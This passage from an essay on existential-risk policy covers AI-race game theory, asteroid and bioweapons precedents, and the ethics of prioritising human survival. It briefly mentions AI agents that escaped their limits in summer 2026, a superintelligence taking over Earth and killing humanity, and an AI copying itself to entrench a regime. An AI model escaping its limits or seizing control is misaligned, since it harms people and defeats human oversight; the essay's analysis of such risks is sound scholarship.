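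Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic. In Tan's model, a race is already under way and each country compares deploying AGI first with letting its rival do so. A misaligned AGI would ruin both countries in either case, so the cost of the catastrophe cancels out of the comparison. With I the cost of deployment, π the probability that the AGI is safe and S the loser's share of the prize, a country deploys once the prize is worth more than

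I ÷ ((1 − 2S) × π)

and the size of the catastrophe does not appear at all. A country that considers itself more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry as the possible catastrophe gets worse. Sharing the prize would help. If I is 10 and π is 0.5, the threshold is 20 when the loser gets nothing but 100 when the loser gets 40%.

Tan's result depends on the assumption that somebody will deploy. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, considers what happens if both sides could hold back. Suppose one side refrains from building superintelligence. The other, by building it, would win a prize W with probability 1 − p and cause a catastrophe of size D with probability p. The post shows that building is worthwhile only if

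p < W ÷ (W + D)

If the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. With the AI Impacts survey's median estimate of 5%, mutual restraint is stable for governments that think catastrophe more than 19 times as bad as victory is good. With the superforecasters' 0.38%, the ratio has to be about 260. (Both estimates allow for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence, so the chance of catastrophe if somebody does should be somewhat higher.)

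The models differ mainly on whether a government can still persuade its rival to wait. If it can, what the two governments do depends greatly on how dangerous they believe superintelligence to be. Otherwise, believing the warnings may not change what either does.

### Catastrophes outside experience

Bostrom also lists obstacles that would exist even if one government ruled the world. Existential risk cuts across disciplines, and its largest questions do not suit familiar research methods. People's moral feelings respond weakly to very large numbers. Societies usually handle danger by waiting for an accident, limiting the damage and improving their precautions, but nobody can learn from extinction. Few institutions are good at acting on hypothetical harm, and Bostrom worries that politicians could cite an unmeasurable threat to justify aggression, expensive security agencies or restrictions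 on civil liberties. Changes of government add to the difficulty, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the example of President Trump cancelling President Biden's executive order on AI.

The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener calls the neglect of rare catastrophes the "tragedy of the uncommons". In the tragedy of the commons, people ruin a shared resource such as a fishery because each gains by taking more. In a 2005 review of two books on catastrophe, Wiener pointed out that societies often avoid this outcome because they notice growing scarcity, for instance through rising prices, and adapt their institutions. Countries even agreed to protect the ozone layer, which a strict theory of free-riding would not have predicted. But a sudden, rare disaster may come without warning and leave no time to adapt.

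Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, blames underinvestment on both psychology and politics. People judge an event's likelihood partly by how easily they remember an example, and nobody remembers a human extinction. The usual deterrents are also weak, because a court could not punish a company after human extinction and, as Sundaram (2023) notes in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, no insurer could pay out. Wiener thinks people's inability to learn from experience of extinction is the best reason for early precautions, ahead of uncertainty about the odds.

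Wiener also expects experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, which doesn't fit AI very well. The post on the AI race cites an October 2025 poll in which 53% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would someday destroy humanity. People may have found examples of such a catastrophe in fiction, since history has none.

Scientists have sometimes restricted their own research before it harmed anyone. In 1974, biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms asked their colleagues to postpone some experiments. Sundaram reports that, as far as anyone can know, the others complied. A conference at Asilomar in California the next year produced guidelines that shaped regulation in America and elsewhere. But the researchers gave up some months of work, with no lead over a hostile power at stake, and they kept biological warfare off the agenda.

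### Asteroids

In 1992, a NASA working group proposed an international search for large asteroids and comets that might hit Earth. Two years later, astronomers watched pieces of a comet strike Jupiter and leave dark marks about as wide as Earth. In 1998, NASA promised Congress that within ten years it would find 90% of near-Earth objects at least a kilometre across. An object of this size hits Earth about once every 500,000 years and could devastate the world.

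Marginal Revolution's *Asteroid Deflection as a Public Good* (2009) quotes a National Academy of Sciences report that NASA was close to its target and that no other country had an active government survey. Barrett's theory would predict this, since one country was doing the work for everyone. But the article also criticizes how much less people spent on asteroids than on preventing airline crashes, even though a person's lifetime risk of dying was about the same for both. The American search cost only about $4 million a year at the time.

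NASA reached the 90% target soon afterwards, and astronomers have now found about 95% of these objects. In 2005, Congress also asked NASA to find 90% of objects at least 140 metres across by 2020, but astronomers had found less than half by 2025. An object 140 metres across could destroy a large region, though not humanity.

Funding for asteroid defence grew slowly, and a visible event may have helped. In 2013, an asteroid about 19 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and sent more than 1,000 people to hospital, most with cuts from broken glass. By the mid-2020s, NASA was spending roughly $300 million a year on planetary defence, about 1% of its budget. Much of this was for a space telescope to look for objects not yet found.

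NASA also tested a defence in September 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one. The mission, called DART, cost about $325 million. The crash shortened the orbit by about 33 minutes, well above the 73 seconds required for success. Europe launched a probe in 2024 to study the result.

The warning system was tested soon afterwards, in December 2024, when a telescope in Chile found 2024 YR4, an asteroid large enough to destroy a city. By 18 February 2025, NASA put the chance that it would hit Earth in 2032 at 3.1%, the highest it had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. Within a week, more observations had brought the figure close to zero. Those observations settled the question without debate, whereas the forecasters who disagreed about AI hardly changed their views after months of argument.

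Governments did take up the asteroid risk, but only after decades. Barrett's confidence applied to an asteroid that astronomers had already found. Paying to look for an asteroid that may not exist is much less attractive to governments, and the risk from superintelligence is closer to that case.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no formal system for checking that its members comply. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979, anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

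Negotiators spent much of the 1990s drafting a system of inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and could expose the secrets of companies and biodefence laboratories. In 2022, the convention's members set up a working group that put verification back on the agenda. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), negotiators had agreed or nearly agreed on 93.5% of the group's text by August 2026 and had five working days left, in December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the convention's 2022 conference, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding".

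The Biological Weapons Convention's support unit had three staff until the 2022 conference added a fourth, and in the early 2020s the convention cost its members between $1 million and $2 million a year. By comparison, the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons has about 500 staff and a budget of around €80 million. The unit depends on donors for much of its practical work. For example, UNODA's *Voluntary contributions support BWC implementation* describes how it sought outside funding to help African countries apply the convention. The Government of Canada's *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BTWC)* (2026) records a single grant of $4.5 million over three years, comparable to the convention's whole budget for that period.

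The convention's support unit is severely underfunded, but work against biological weapons as a whole is not. The United States has spent billions of dollars a year on biodefence since letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001. Much of that money buys vaccines and drugs for Americans, while the support unit serves every member of the convention. States pay for their own protection and underfund the shared body, as the public-goods argument predicts.

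But the convention has no inspectors mainly because governments do not want foreign inspectors in their laboratories, or do not believe that inspections would work. Free-riding can't be the main reason, since any large member could easily pay for the support unit many times over. CBW Events also credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared. But governments give up little by forgoing a weapon that is not very useful, and the United States had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed.

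### Which history superintelligence resembles

| Condition | Asteroids | Biological weapons | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists can calculate the odds | Yes | No | No |
| People have seen a smaller case | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Protection is cheap | Yes | An institution is cheap | Research is cheap; restraint is not |
| One state can act alone | Yes | No | For some research only |
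| No rival gains from the danger | Yes | No | No |

The biological weapons convention did not get a proper staff, even though there was a visible precedent and the cost was low. The more important differences between asteroids and biological weapons are probably that astronomers can calculate the odds of an impact, that one country can deflect an asteroid by itself, and that no country gains from leaving asteroids alone. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences matters most. The ozone agreement suggests that countries can address a problem even when it requires cooperation, although its members could see the damage and industry had substitutes for the harmful chemicals.

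Superintelligence is more like biological weapons than asteroids, but it would be harder to give up. Most armies had little use for anthrax, whereas Abraham and colleagues cite estimates that AI could be worth $17 trillion to $26 trillion a year to the world economy. Giving up even a small part of that would cost far more than a space telescope. The AI agents that escaped their limits in the summer of 2026 are a loose precedent, but they caused too little harm to have the effect that the Chelyabinsk meteor had.

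Superintelligence is also easier for governments to monitor than biological weapons, because training the most advanced models takes huge amounts of computing power, which is easier to detect than a few flasks in a laboratory. Most of the leading companies are American, so the United States could slow much of the field by itself, at least for a while. The history of asteroid defence suggests that a single government could also fund research generously without a treaty, so the difficulty of stopping the race to build superintelligence does not excuse governments from funding it.

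### Perhaps officials think the risk is small

A simpler explanation for small budgets is that officials consider extinction from AI extremely unlikely, in which case nobody needs a theory of free-riding to explain them. A low probability would not be enough, however, since governments pay to guard against less likely events. The chance that a kilometre-wide asteroid hits Earth in any given 78 years is about

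78 ÷ 500,000 ≈ 0.016%

while the superforecasters gave extinction from AI by 2100, also 78 years away at the time, a probability more than 20 times as high. An asteroid of that size would probably leave survivors, too. Yet NASA's planetary defence budget is about 30 times what Congress allowed the American AI safety institute for 2024. Officials who think this is the right balance must put the risk from AI far below the superforecasters' estimate, trust calculations from craters and orbits much more than human judgement, or doubt that more money would help. The last two are reasonable positions, but both are different from thinking the risk small.

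Some evidence suggests that governments underinvest more because they doubt the risk, or because of the failure of imagination that Wiener describes, than because they are free-riding. If free-riding were the main problem, large countries would pay the most and small ones would leave it to them. But Britain's AI Security Institute has several times the funding of its American counterpart, although Britain's economy is about an eighth the size of America's. A free-riding government that believed in the danger would also take precautions that mainly helped its own citizens. Britain left a loss-of-control scenario out of its risk register, a decision that didn't depend on other countries.

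The race is harder to separate from disbelief in the danger, because each reinforces the other. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, countries are trapped in a prisoner's dilemma exactly when they think the danger is small compared with the prize. Officials in a race also have a motive to believe that it is safe. Offering a treaty with reliable inspections would help to tell the two explanations apart, because a government that feared the danger but felt forced to race should be interested, while one that thought the danger negligible would see only the drawbacks of slowing down. Britain's proposed compact could become such a test if it gains real obligations and a way to check that countries meet them.

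The most direct evidence would come from asking officials anonymously how large they think the risk is, then comparing their answers with what their governments spend. If ministers and their advisers typically put the risk at 5%, treaties and cost-sharing would be the obvious remedies. If they put it at one in a million, a treaty would have little chance until they were persuaded that the risk was higher.

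## Philosophical arguments for putting human survival first

Two officials who both put the chance of extinction at 5% could still disagree about how much to spend on preventing it if they disagreed about how bad it would be. Eight billion deaths would be horrific, but many philosophers think they would be only a small part of the loss. The case for ranking survival above almost every other aim depends largely on whether these philosophers are right.

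### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asks which of the two differences is greater. He thinks most people would choose the difference between peace and the first war. Psychologists have since tested this guess.

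Those people would be right if only the number of deaths mattered. With today's population, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people and the second another 80 million. Parfit nevertheless believes that the difference between the two wars is "very much greater", because only the second ends human history. The first would leave 80 million survivors, roughly the world's population three thousand years ago, who might rebuild. Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history took a day, everything so far would have taken less than a second.

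Parfit expects two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who think the best outcome is the one with the most happiness, would object to extinction because it would prevent all the happiness that future people could have had. Others see little value in a sum of happiness but care about science, art and progress towards a just world, and they would object because it would prevent future achievements. The best-known calculation of the loss from extinction uses the first group's reasoning.

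### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom supposes that a billion people could live sustainably on Earth for a billion years. If each lives for about a century, that makes

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

An action that lowers existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth

10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives

or a hundred million. If only the eight billion people alive today count, the same action saves an expected 80 lives. Including future generations makes the benefit more than a million times larger.

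This is Bostrom's most cautious estimate. If people settled space, he thinks there could be at least 10³⁴ years of human life, and if most future minds ran on computers, at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He gives the last figure a 1% chance of being correct. On that basis, he values reducing existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, although his figures give 10³⁰. This error of a factor of ten billion doesn't change his conclusion, because either number is far larger than the value of any ordinary good. Bostrom suggests that even saving a billion lives would matter mainly through its effect, good or bad, on existential risk.

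The calculation depends on at least six premises:

- Future lives would be good on the whole.
- Their value adds up, so two equally good lives are worth twice as much as one.
- A life counts the same whenever it takes place, and whether or not the person already exists.
- If humanity got through the present dangers, it would last for something like a billion years.
- A tiny chance of a vast benefit is worth its full expected value.
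- Someone can identify an action that lowers the risk and doesn't accidentally raise it.

Bostrom acknowledges that the first three assumptions are simplifications and says he could relax them. The fourth fails if high risk persists in later centuries, and the fifth is itself controversial. The sixth involves a change of one in a hundred million, which nobody could detect, so a person who accepted everything else would still not know which project to fund.

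Parfit's comparison also assumes that the survivors of the first war would probably recover. On Bostrom's figures, if recovery were certain, the loss from the second war would be over a million times the loss from the first. If there were instead a 10% chance that the survivors never recovered and humanity lost its future, the expected loss from the first war would be 10¹⁵ lives, and the second would add 9 × 10¹⁵, only nine times as much. If permanent collapse were more likely than recovery, the ordinary answer to Parfit's question would be correct even for someone who shared his values.

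### Whether it is good to create happy people

The argument depends most on its third premise, which many philosophers reject. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. People who never exist cannot miss anything, so their absence is no loss to anyone. The philosopher Owen Clifton, whose paper on extinction Queen's University has summarised, puts the common objection to utilitarianism this way: "we have reason to make people happy, not to make happy people".

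On a person-affecting view, extinction is bad only because of the deaths of everyone alive, their pain, and the dread of those who see the end coming. Parfit's second difference shrinks to 80 million deaths. If everyone freely chose not to have children and the last generation lived out its life in comfort, there might be nothing to object to. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes "equivalence views", which broadly fit this description, from "further-loss views" such as Parfit's, on which the end of humanity is bad in addition to the deaths. On either kind of view, it would be a catastrophe if a superintelligence killed everyone. The person-affecting view removes the factor of a million, but an official who holds it can still compare eight billion deaths with the other deaths a government might prevent.

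Parfit defends the idea that existence can benefit a person. If a doctor saves a baby just after its life begins, and the life goes well, the doctor has benefited that person. It would be odd if saving the life at that moment benefited the person but starting it did not. The usual objection is that a benefit must leave someone better off than they would otherwise have been, and never existing is not a worse condition for anyone to be in. Parfit replies that starting to exist may be *good* for a person without being *better* for them than the alternative. He claims only that this belief is defensible, and it is. But it is not enough to support Bostrom's argument, because although a happy person may have reason to be glad that their parents had them, a couple who decide not to have a child have not deprived anyone of a benefit.

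Person-affecting views have a serious problem of their own, which Parfit calls the non-identity problem. The philosopher Robert Merrihew Adams (1989), in a discussion of Parfit's book, explains that if his parents had conceived a child more than a month earlier or later than they conceived him, that child would not have been him. Any large change in policy alters who meets whom and when they have children. Parfit suggests that after at most three centuries, nobody alive would have existed if the policy had been different. Suppose a government chooses a cheap way of storing nuclear waste, and the waste kills thousands of people in the distant future. If their lives were worth living, the policy was not worse for them, because they would never have been born without it. A strict person-affecting view therefore has no objection to the policy. Parfit found this so troubling that he thought philosophers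 should, if possible, hide the problem from the people who decide on nuclear power.

Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion, so future people must count in some way. But they could count even if Bostrom's premise is false. One could hold that whoever lives in the future should have a good life, yet deny that there should be more people. This would explain why the waste dump is wrong without implying that a peaceful end to humanity would be wrong too.

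Parfit also tests the person-affecting view with two medical programmes. One treats a condition in pregnant women that would otherwise leave their children with a disability. The other advises women with another condition to wait two months before conceiving, so that each has a different, healthy child. Parfit thinks the programmes are equally worthwhile if they prevent the same number of disabilities, even though only the first makes any particular child better off. Adams is unsure, and changes the example so that the first programme treats eleven-year-olds. He expects most people to put these children ahead of children not yet conceived. If he is right, existing people have a special claim, though future people may have claims too.

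Adding up lives leads to other difficulties. If more happiness is always better, then for any population of ten billion people with excellent lives, some far larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Parfit calls this the Repugnant Conclusion. Clifton points out that a dystopia could contain more total happiness than a utopia by being bigger, so a utilitarian cannot explain why losing a utopia would be terrible and losing a dystopia would not. Adams suggests that once enough people are alive at any one time, adding more at the same level of well-being does not make things better. This would undermine Bostrom's largest figures, which assume space filled with people or computers filled with minds. It would affect the figure of 10¹⁶ less, because that figure assumes only a billion people at a time. However, Adams doubts that anyone can rank whole futures in this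 way.

The first premise is also open to doubt. In his survey *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (2023), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen notes that Parfit himself later wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good. David Benatar thinks it would be better if there were no more people at all. Others point to how badly people treat animals, and Mogensen adds that people might treat conscious machines just as badly. If the future contains more suffering than happiness, survival is enormously bad by Bostrom's multiplication. Da Silva argues in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction* (2015) that large enough gains to people alive now could make even the loss of a good future worth accepting. On Bostrom's figures, though, each living person would have to gain more than a million lifetimes' worth of happiness, so such a trade is realistic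 only if the future is short.

Someone unsure of Bostrom's moral premises could multiply the hundred million lives by the chance that the premises are correct. A 1% chance would leave one million lives, which is still far more than 80. However, this treats the truth of a moral theory as an ordinary gamble and assumes that a life is worth the same amount under each theory. Philosophers have no agreed method for making such comparisons. Bostrom's premises are respectable but contested, and a government that based its whole policy on 10¹⁶ lives would be relying heavily on one side of an unresolved argument.

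### Whether the date of extinction matters

Humanity will die out eventually, so preventing extinction means postponing it. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that from an impersonal point of view it does not matter when the end comes. He thinks people have good reason to care about the survival of the species, but that the reason is local and personal. They want successors who will remember them and value their work, in the same way that many people want children. This wish can be a central part of a good life, but it can also go too far, for example if people have children who they know will suffer.

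One reply is that everyone dies eventually too, and it still matters whether someone dies at 20 or at 80, but this works only for those who already reject the person-affecting view. A person who dies at 20 loses sixty years, whereas after extinction there is nobody to lose anything. A better answer, from Parfit's second group, is that if a cure for dementia, a just society or an understanding of the universe is worth having for its own sake, then an end that comes before people achieve these things is worse than one that comes afterwards. This gives a reason to care about timing without counting lives, although the reason would weaken once people had done most of what was worth doing.

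Lenman could also say that postponing extinction only shifts the loss to a later generation. If every generation wants successors, some generation must be disappointed, and it is hard to see why it should be a later one. That seems right from a viewpoint that favors no generation, but governments act for people who are alive now. These people have the wish that Lenman describes, and most of them also want to stay alive. His argument undermines the claim that extinction is a million times worse than eight billion deaths, but it gives officials no reason to be unconcerned about extinction in the next few decades.

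### Reasons that do not count future lives

Adams prefers to think of the human future as a vast shared project, or a network of overlapping ones. It includes the search for knowledge, the attempt to build a fairer and more peaceful society, particular artistic and cultural traditions, and people's hopes for their grandchildren. He thinks people owe this project loyalty, and that even visitors from another planet would owe it respect. Continuity matters on this view, as well as quality. People care about the shape of their whole lives, not only about how pleasant each moment is, and Adams thinks the same holds for human history.

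Bostrom's broad definition of "humanity" could include superintelligent machines that replaced people. But if machines killed the people carrying on the project Adams describes, that would be a terrible break in it, however happy the machines were afterwards. The project might continue if people gradually handed it on to machines that understood and cared about it.

Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, considers the related argument that humanity has value in itself and that the right response to that value is to try to sustain it. People already think this way about great works of art and natural wonders. They want to save a cathedral for its own sake, not to maximise the number of cathedrals. But preserving humanity requires knowing what counts as humanity, and Mogensen points out that the survival of radically alien descendants might not count as preserving it.

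The philosopher Samuel Scheffler starts from what present people value. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. He also considers a scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone has become infertile. Nobody dies early in the second case, yet Scheffler expects widespread despair. There would be little point in starting decades of cancer research, and even reading, music and friendship might lose some of their appeal. He concludes that the existence of strangers not yet born matters to people more than they realise, and in some ways more than their own survival.

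Scheffler's claim is partly a prediction, and people might cope better than he expects. It also seems to support concern for only a limited number of future generations, since few people stop working because the sun will eventually make Earth uninhabitable. The argument is still useful to someone who accepts a person-affecting view, because it shows that the end of humanity would be bad for people who already exist, even if it killed none of them.

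In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard argue that if everyone alive agreed to bring about human extinction, this would wrong earlier people who gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. An example from Parfit helps answer the doubt that anything can be bad for the dead. He describes a parent in exile whose mistakes ruin the children's lives after the parent's death. If the parent strongly wanted to be a successful parent, it is plausible that their own life went worse as a result. A more serious difficulty is that people have also sacrificed themselves for empires and religions that nobody now has a duty to maintain. A debt to the past probably adds something to the case for survival, but it is unlikely to be enough on its own.

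Uncertainty about values is another reason to put survival first, because extinction is irreversible, while survivors can change their minds about what is good and act on what they learn. Parfit thinks non-religious ethics is a very young subject, since many people have studied it systematically only since about 1960. It would be rash to end the inquiry so soon. The weakness in this argument is that survivors may not use their options well. They could also lose them, for instance to a permanent dictatorship, so anyone who wants to keep options open should worry about more than extinction.

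These grounds explain why extinction would be worse than the deaths involved, and they make a strong case for giving survival a high priority. But none of them gives a number that can be compared with 10¹⁶, and they do not imply that a one-in-a-hundred-million reduction in risk outweighs a hundred million lives. Someone who relied on them would still have to weigh survival against other serious aims.

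### Maxipok and the value of survival

Bostrom's maxipok rule is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. It differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Since humanity can never rule out sudden destruction, Bostrom jokes that following maximin would mean partying as if there were no tomorrow.

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped develop longtermism, and Guive Assadi challenge the maxipok rule in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They accept that the long-term future matters enormously, but they think maxipok makes sense only if nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and nobody can bring about the few in between. They call this assumption Dichotomy. If it is false, people may be able to do more good by improving the future survivors would have than by making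 survival more likely.

They separate these two effects with a formula. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if humanity does avoid it, with catastrophe itself set at zero. The gain from an action x, compared with a baseline b, is

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

where the first part comes from greater safety and the second from a better future. Suppose that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and that the future would then score 50 on average, on a scale where 100 is the best achievable. A government can afford one of two programmes.

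| Choice | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Average value if avoided | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 80% | 50 | 40.0 |
| Make AI safer | 82% | 50 | 41.0 |
| Improve the institutions that will govern AI | 80% | 53 | 42.4 |

Under Maxipok, the first programme is better because it raises the chance of survival from 80% to 82%. But the second, which raises the value of survival from 50 to 53, adds more than twice as much expected value, because it is a proportional increase of 6% rather than 2.5%. There is also more room to improve the value of survival than its probability. Removing all the remaining risk would raise the expected value from 40 to 50, while making survival as good as possible would raise it to 80. If the chance of catastrophe were only 10%, removing it entirely would raise the expected value by just a ninth.

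Following maxipok can even be harmful. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a 1% risk that terrorists use biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would eliminate this risk, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable for as long as civilisation lasted. If a future in which humanity survives without such a government is worth 100, forming one lowers the expected value from 99 to 95. Someone following maxipok would still form it, because it removes the risk of extinction from such an attack.

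Forethought examines three defences of Dichotomy. The first is that any reasonably good society will gradually become nearly ideal. People in a very rich future would run out of selfish things to buy and might spend the rest of their wealth on doing good. But they might instead spend it on building temples to their god. An immortal dictator might also learn what is good and not care, or avoid finding out.

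The second defence is that there is a limit to how good the future can be, and most surviving societies would come close to it. A world of a hundred billion free and happy people seems nearly as good as anything could be. Few people would accept a 99.9% risk of painless extinction for a small chance of something better. But there seems to be no similar limit to how bad the future can be, since a hell with ten times as many victims is plausibly ten times as bad. Bad futures could then differ greatly in how bad they are, and survival might even be bad on average.

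The third defence is that the best possible use of resources is so much better than any other, perhaps a thousand times better, that any future without it is nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this. For the claim, they cite Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Against it, they cite evidence that sensations grow much more slowly than the stimuli that cause them. Even if the claim is true, different groups might control different parts of space, and only some of them might use their share well. The value of the future would then depend on how much those groups controlled, and could fall anywhere between nearly worthless and the best possible.

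This matters for decisions today only if their effects last. MacAskill and Assadi think AI could make them last, although most reforms fade and a sceptic could say that the effects of everything short of extinction eventually disappear. An AI system assigned to enforce a constitution could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and check itself against the original. A dictator who held power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and then build such a system. They think values or institutions are at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct.

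### The best reply on behalf of maxipok

Bostrom called maxipok a rule of thumb and denied that it had "absolute validity". A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, the forum version of the critique, argues that one should judge such a rule by how often it gives good answers compared with the alternatives. The hypothetical case of a world government shows that maxipok has exceptions, but a rule with exceptions can still be useful.

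The same reader offers a weaker version of Dichotomy. Perhaps most permanent changes that would keep humanity from the best futures would also destroy more than 90% of the future's value. They would then count as existential catastrophes, and maxipok already requires preventing those. A permanent global dictatorship would probably qualify. In the example above, many of the mediocre futures that pull the average down to 50 would then belong in the 20% chance of catastrophe, and a programme to improve institutions would work mainly by reducing that chance. This reply is strong, but it does not cover a future in which a good society and a bad one each control half of space.

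Counting more outcomes as existential catastrophes also makes maxipok less about extinction and less useful for choosing between priorities. Research on controlling AI and a campaign for democratic oversight of the companies that build it, for example, would both reduce existential risk in the broad sense.

The practical argument for maxipok is even stronger. Another commenter points out that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent. Preventing extinction also fits almost all the moral views above, since Lenman, Adams, Scheffler and a strict believer in person-affecting ethics all have some reason to stop a superintelligence from killing everyone. Far fewer people would accept sacrifices now to make a civilisation 5% better a million years from now, and they would first need to know what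 "better" means.

MacAskill and Assadi can partly answer this because some of their proposals do not require agreement about values. Governments could put expiry dates in major treaties, delay claims to territory in space, or stop any one country or company from controlling the most powerful AI. These measures keep choices open, and some would also make extinction less likely. A conflict arises when a government or company offers to protect humanity from dangerous AI by taking sole control of the technology. Someone applying Maxipok would favour the offer if it reduced the total risk of catastrophe even slightly, so they must estimate how likely the protector is to become a permanent tyrant. They should still ask what kind of future the protector would leave if it did not become one.

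## How later risks and very small probabilities change the calculation

Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives assumes that humanity would last about a billion years once it got through the present dangers, and that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit is worth its full expected value. Even a utilitarian might reject these assumptions. Thorstad has examined how the calculation changes if the dangers never end.

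### A constant risk in every century

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) starts from a model by the philosopher Toby Ord. Every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, v. Every century also carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing of value comes after extinction. The expected value of the future, V, is the value of each century multiplied by the chance of surviving it:

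V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + …

There is a quick way to find the sum. With probability 1 − r, humanity survives this century, which is worth v, and then faces a future just like the one it faced before, which is worth V. So

V = (1 − r)(v + V)

and solving for V gives

V = v(1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

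Now suppose that a government cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks as they were. The chance of surviving the century goes up by f × r. Surviving it is worth v + V, which works out at v ÷ r. The gain is therefore

f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

and the level of risk has dropped out. If r is 20% and f is 10%, the risk falls by two percentage points, surviving is worth 5v, and the gain is 0.02 × 5v, or a tenth of a century's value. If the risk starts at 2%, the same proportional cut removes only 0.2 percentage points, but surviving is worth 50v, so the gain is still a tenth of a century. A higher risk leaves more to remove but less of a future to protect.

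Thorstad's model is awkward for people who think both that survival matters more than almost anything and that the danger is great, such as Ord, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. In the model, a high estimate of the risk does not strengthen the case for reducing it, and it weakens the case for a programme that removes a fixed number of percentage points. Removing 0.1 points is worth half the value of one century if the risk is 0.2% per century, but only a two-hundredth of that value if the risk is 20%.

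The model also shrinks Bostrom's figure. With eight billion people in each century and a constant risk of 20%, lowering this century's risk by one millionth of one percentage point saves

10⁻⁸ × 5 × 8 × 10⁹ = 400 lives

compared with 80 if only people alive today count. Future generations make the benefit five times larger, where on Bostrom's assumptions they made it more than a million times larger. Reducing the risk would still be a great good, since cutting 20% to 18% would be worth 800 million lives. It would just no longer be so valuable that nothing else could compete with it.

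More generous assumptions raise the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. Suppose the risk is 20% per century and an action cuts this century's risk by a tenth. If the second century were worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, the action would gain half the value of the present century. If value grew with the square of time, it would gain 4.5 times that value. With no growth, cutting the risk by a tenth in this century and every later one would gain five-ninths of it. The gain is very large only when the risk is low. If the risk is 0.2% per century and value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains about 50,000 times the value of the present century.

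### A time of perils

Most people who think the risk is high do not expect it to stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations might commonly go through a "time of perils", in which they gain the power to destroy themselves before they learn to control it, and that those that survived would be fairly safe.

Suppose that the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one. The centuries after this one are then worth

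v × 0.9999 ÷ 0.0001 = 9,999v

and adding this century makes surviving it worth 10,000v. Cutting the present risk from 20% to 18% now gains

0.02 × 10,000v = 200v

or 200 centuries' value. That is 2,000 times the gain under constant risk, although the present danger and the action are exactly the same.

Thorstad shows that the gain from reducing existential risk depends on the danger passing soon and the later risk being very low. The table gives the value, in centuries, of cutting a 20% risk this century by a tenth.

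| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2.0 | 20 | 200 |
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only the weekend, it makes sense to spend a lot on getting through it. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

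### Why the risk might fall

Some people hope that settling other planets will keep any single disaster from reaching everyone. This would work well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total risk from natural causes at only one in ten thousand per century. Most of his one-in-six estimate of total risk comes from AI and engineered diseases, which could spread to other planets. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a superintelligence could take over Earth and then be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but they probably won't exist for millennia.

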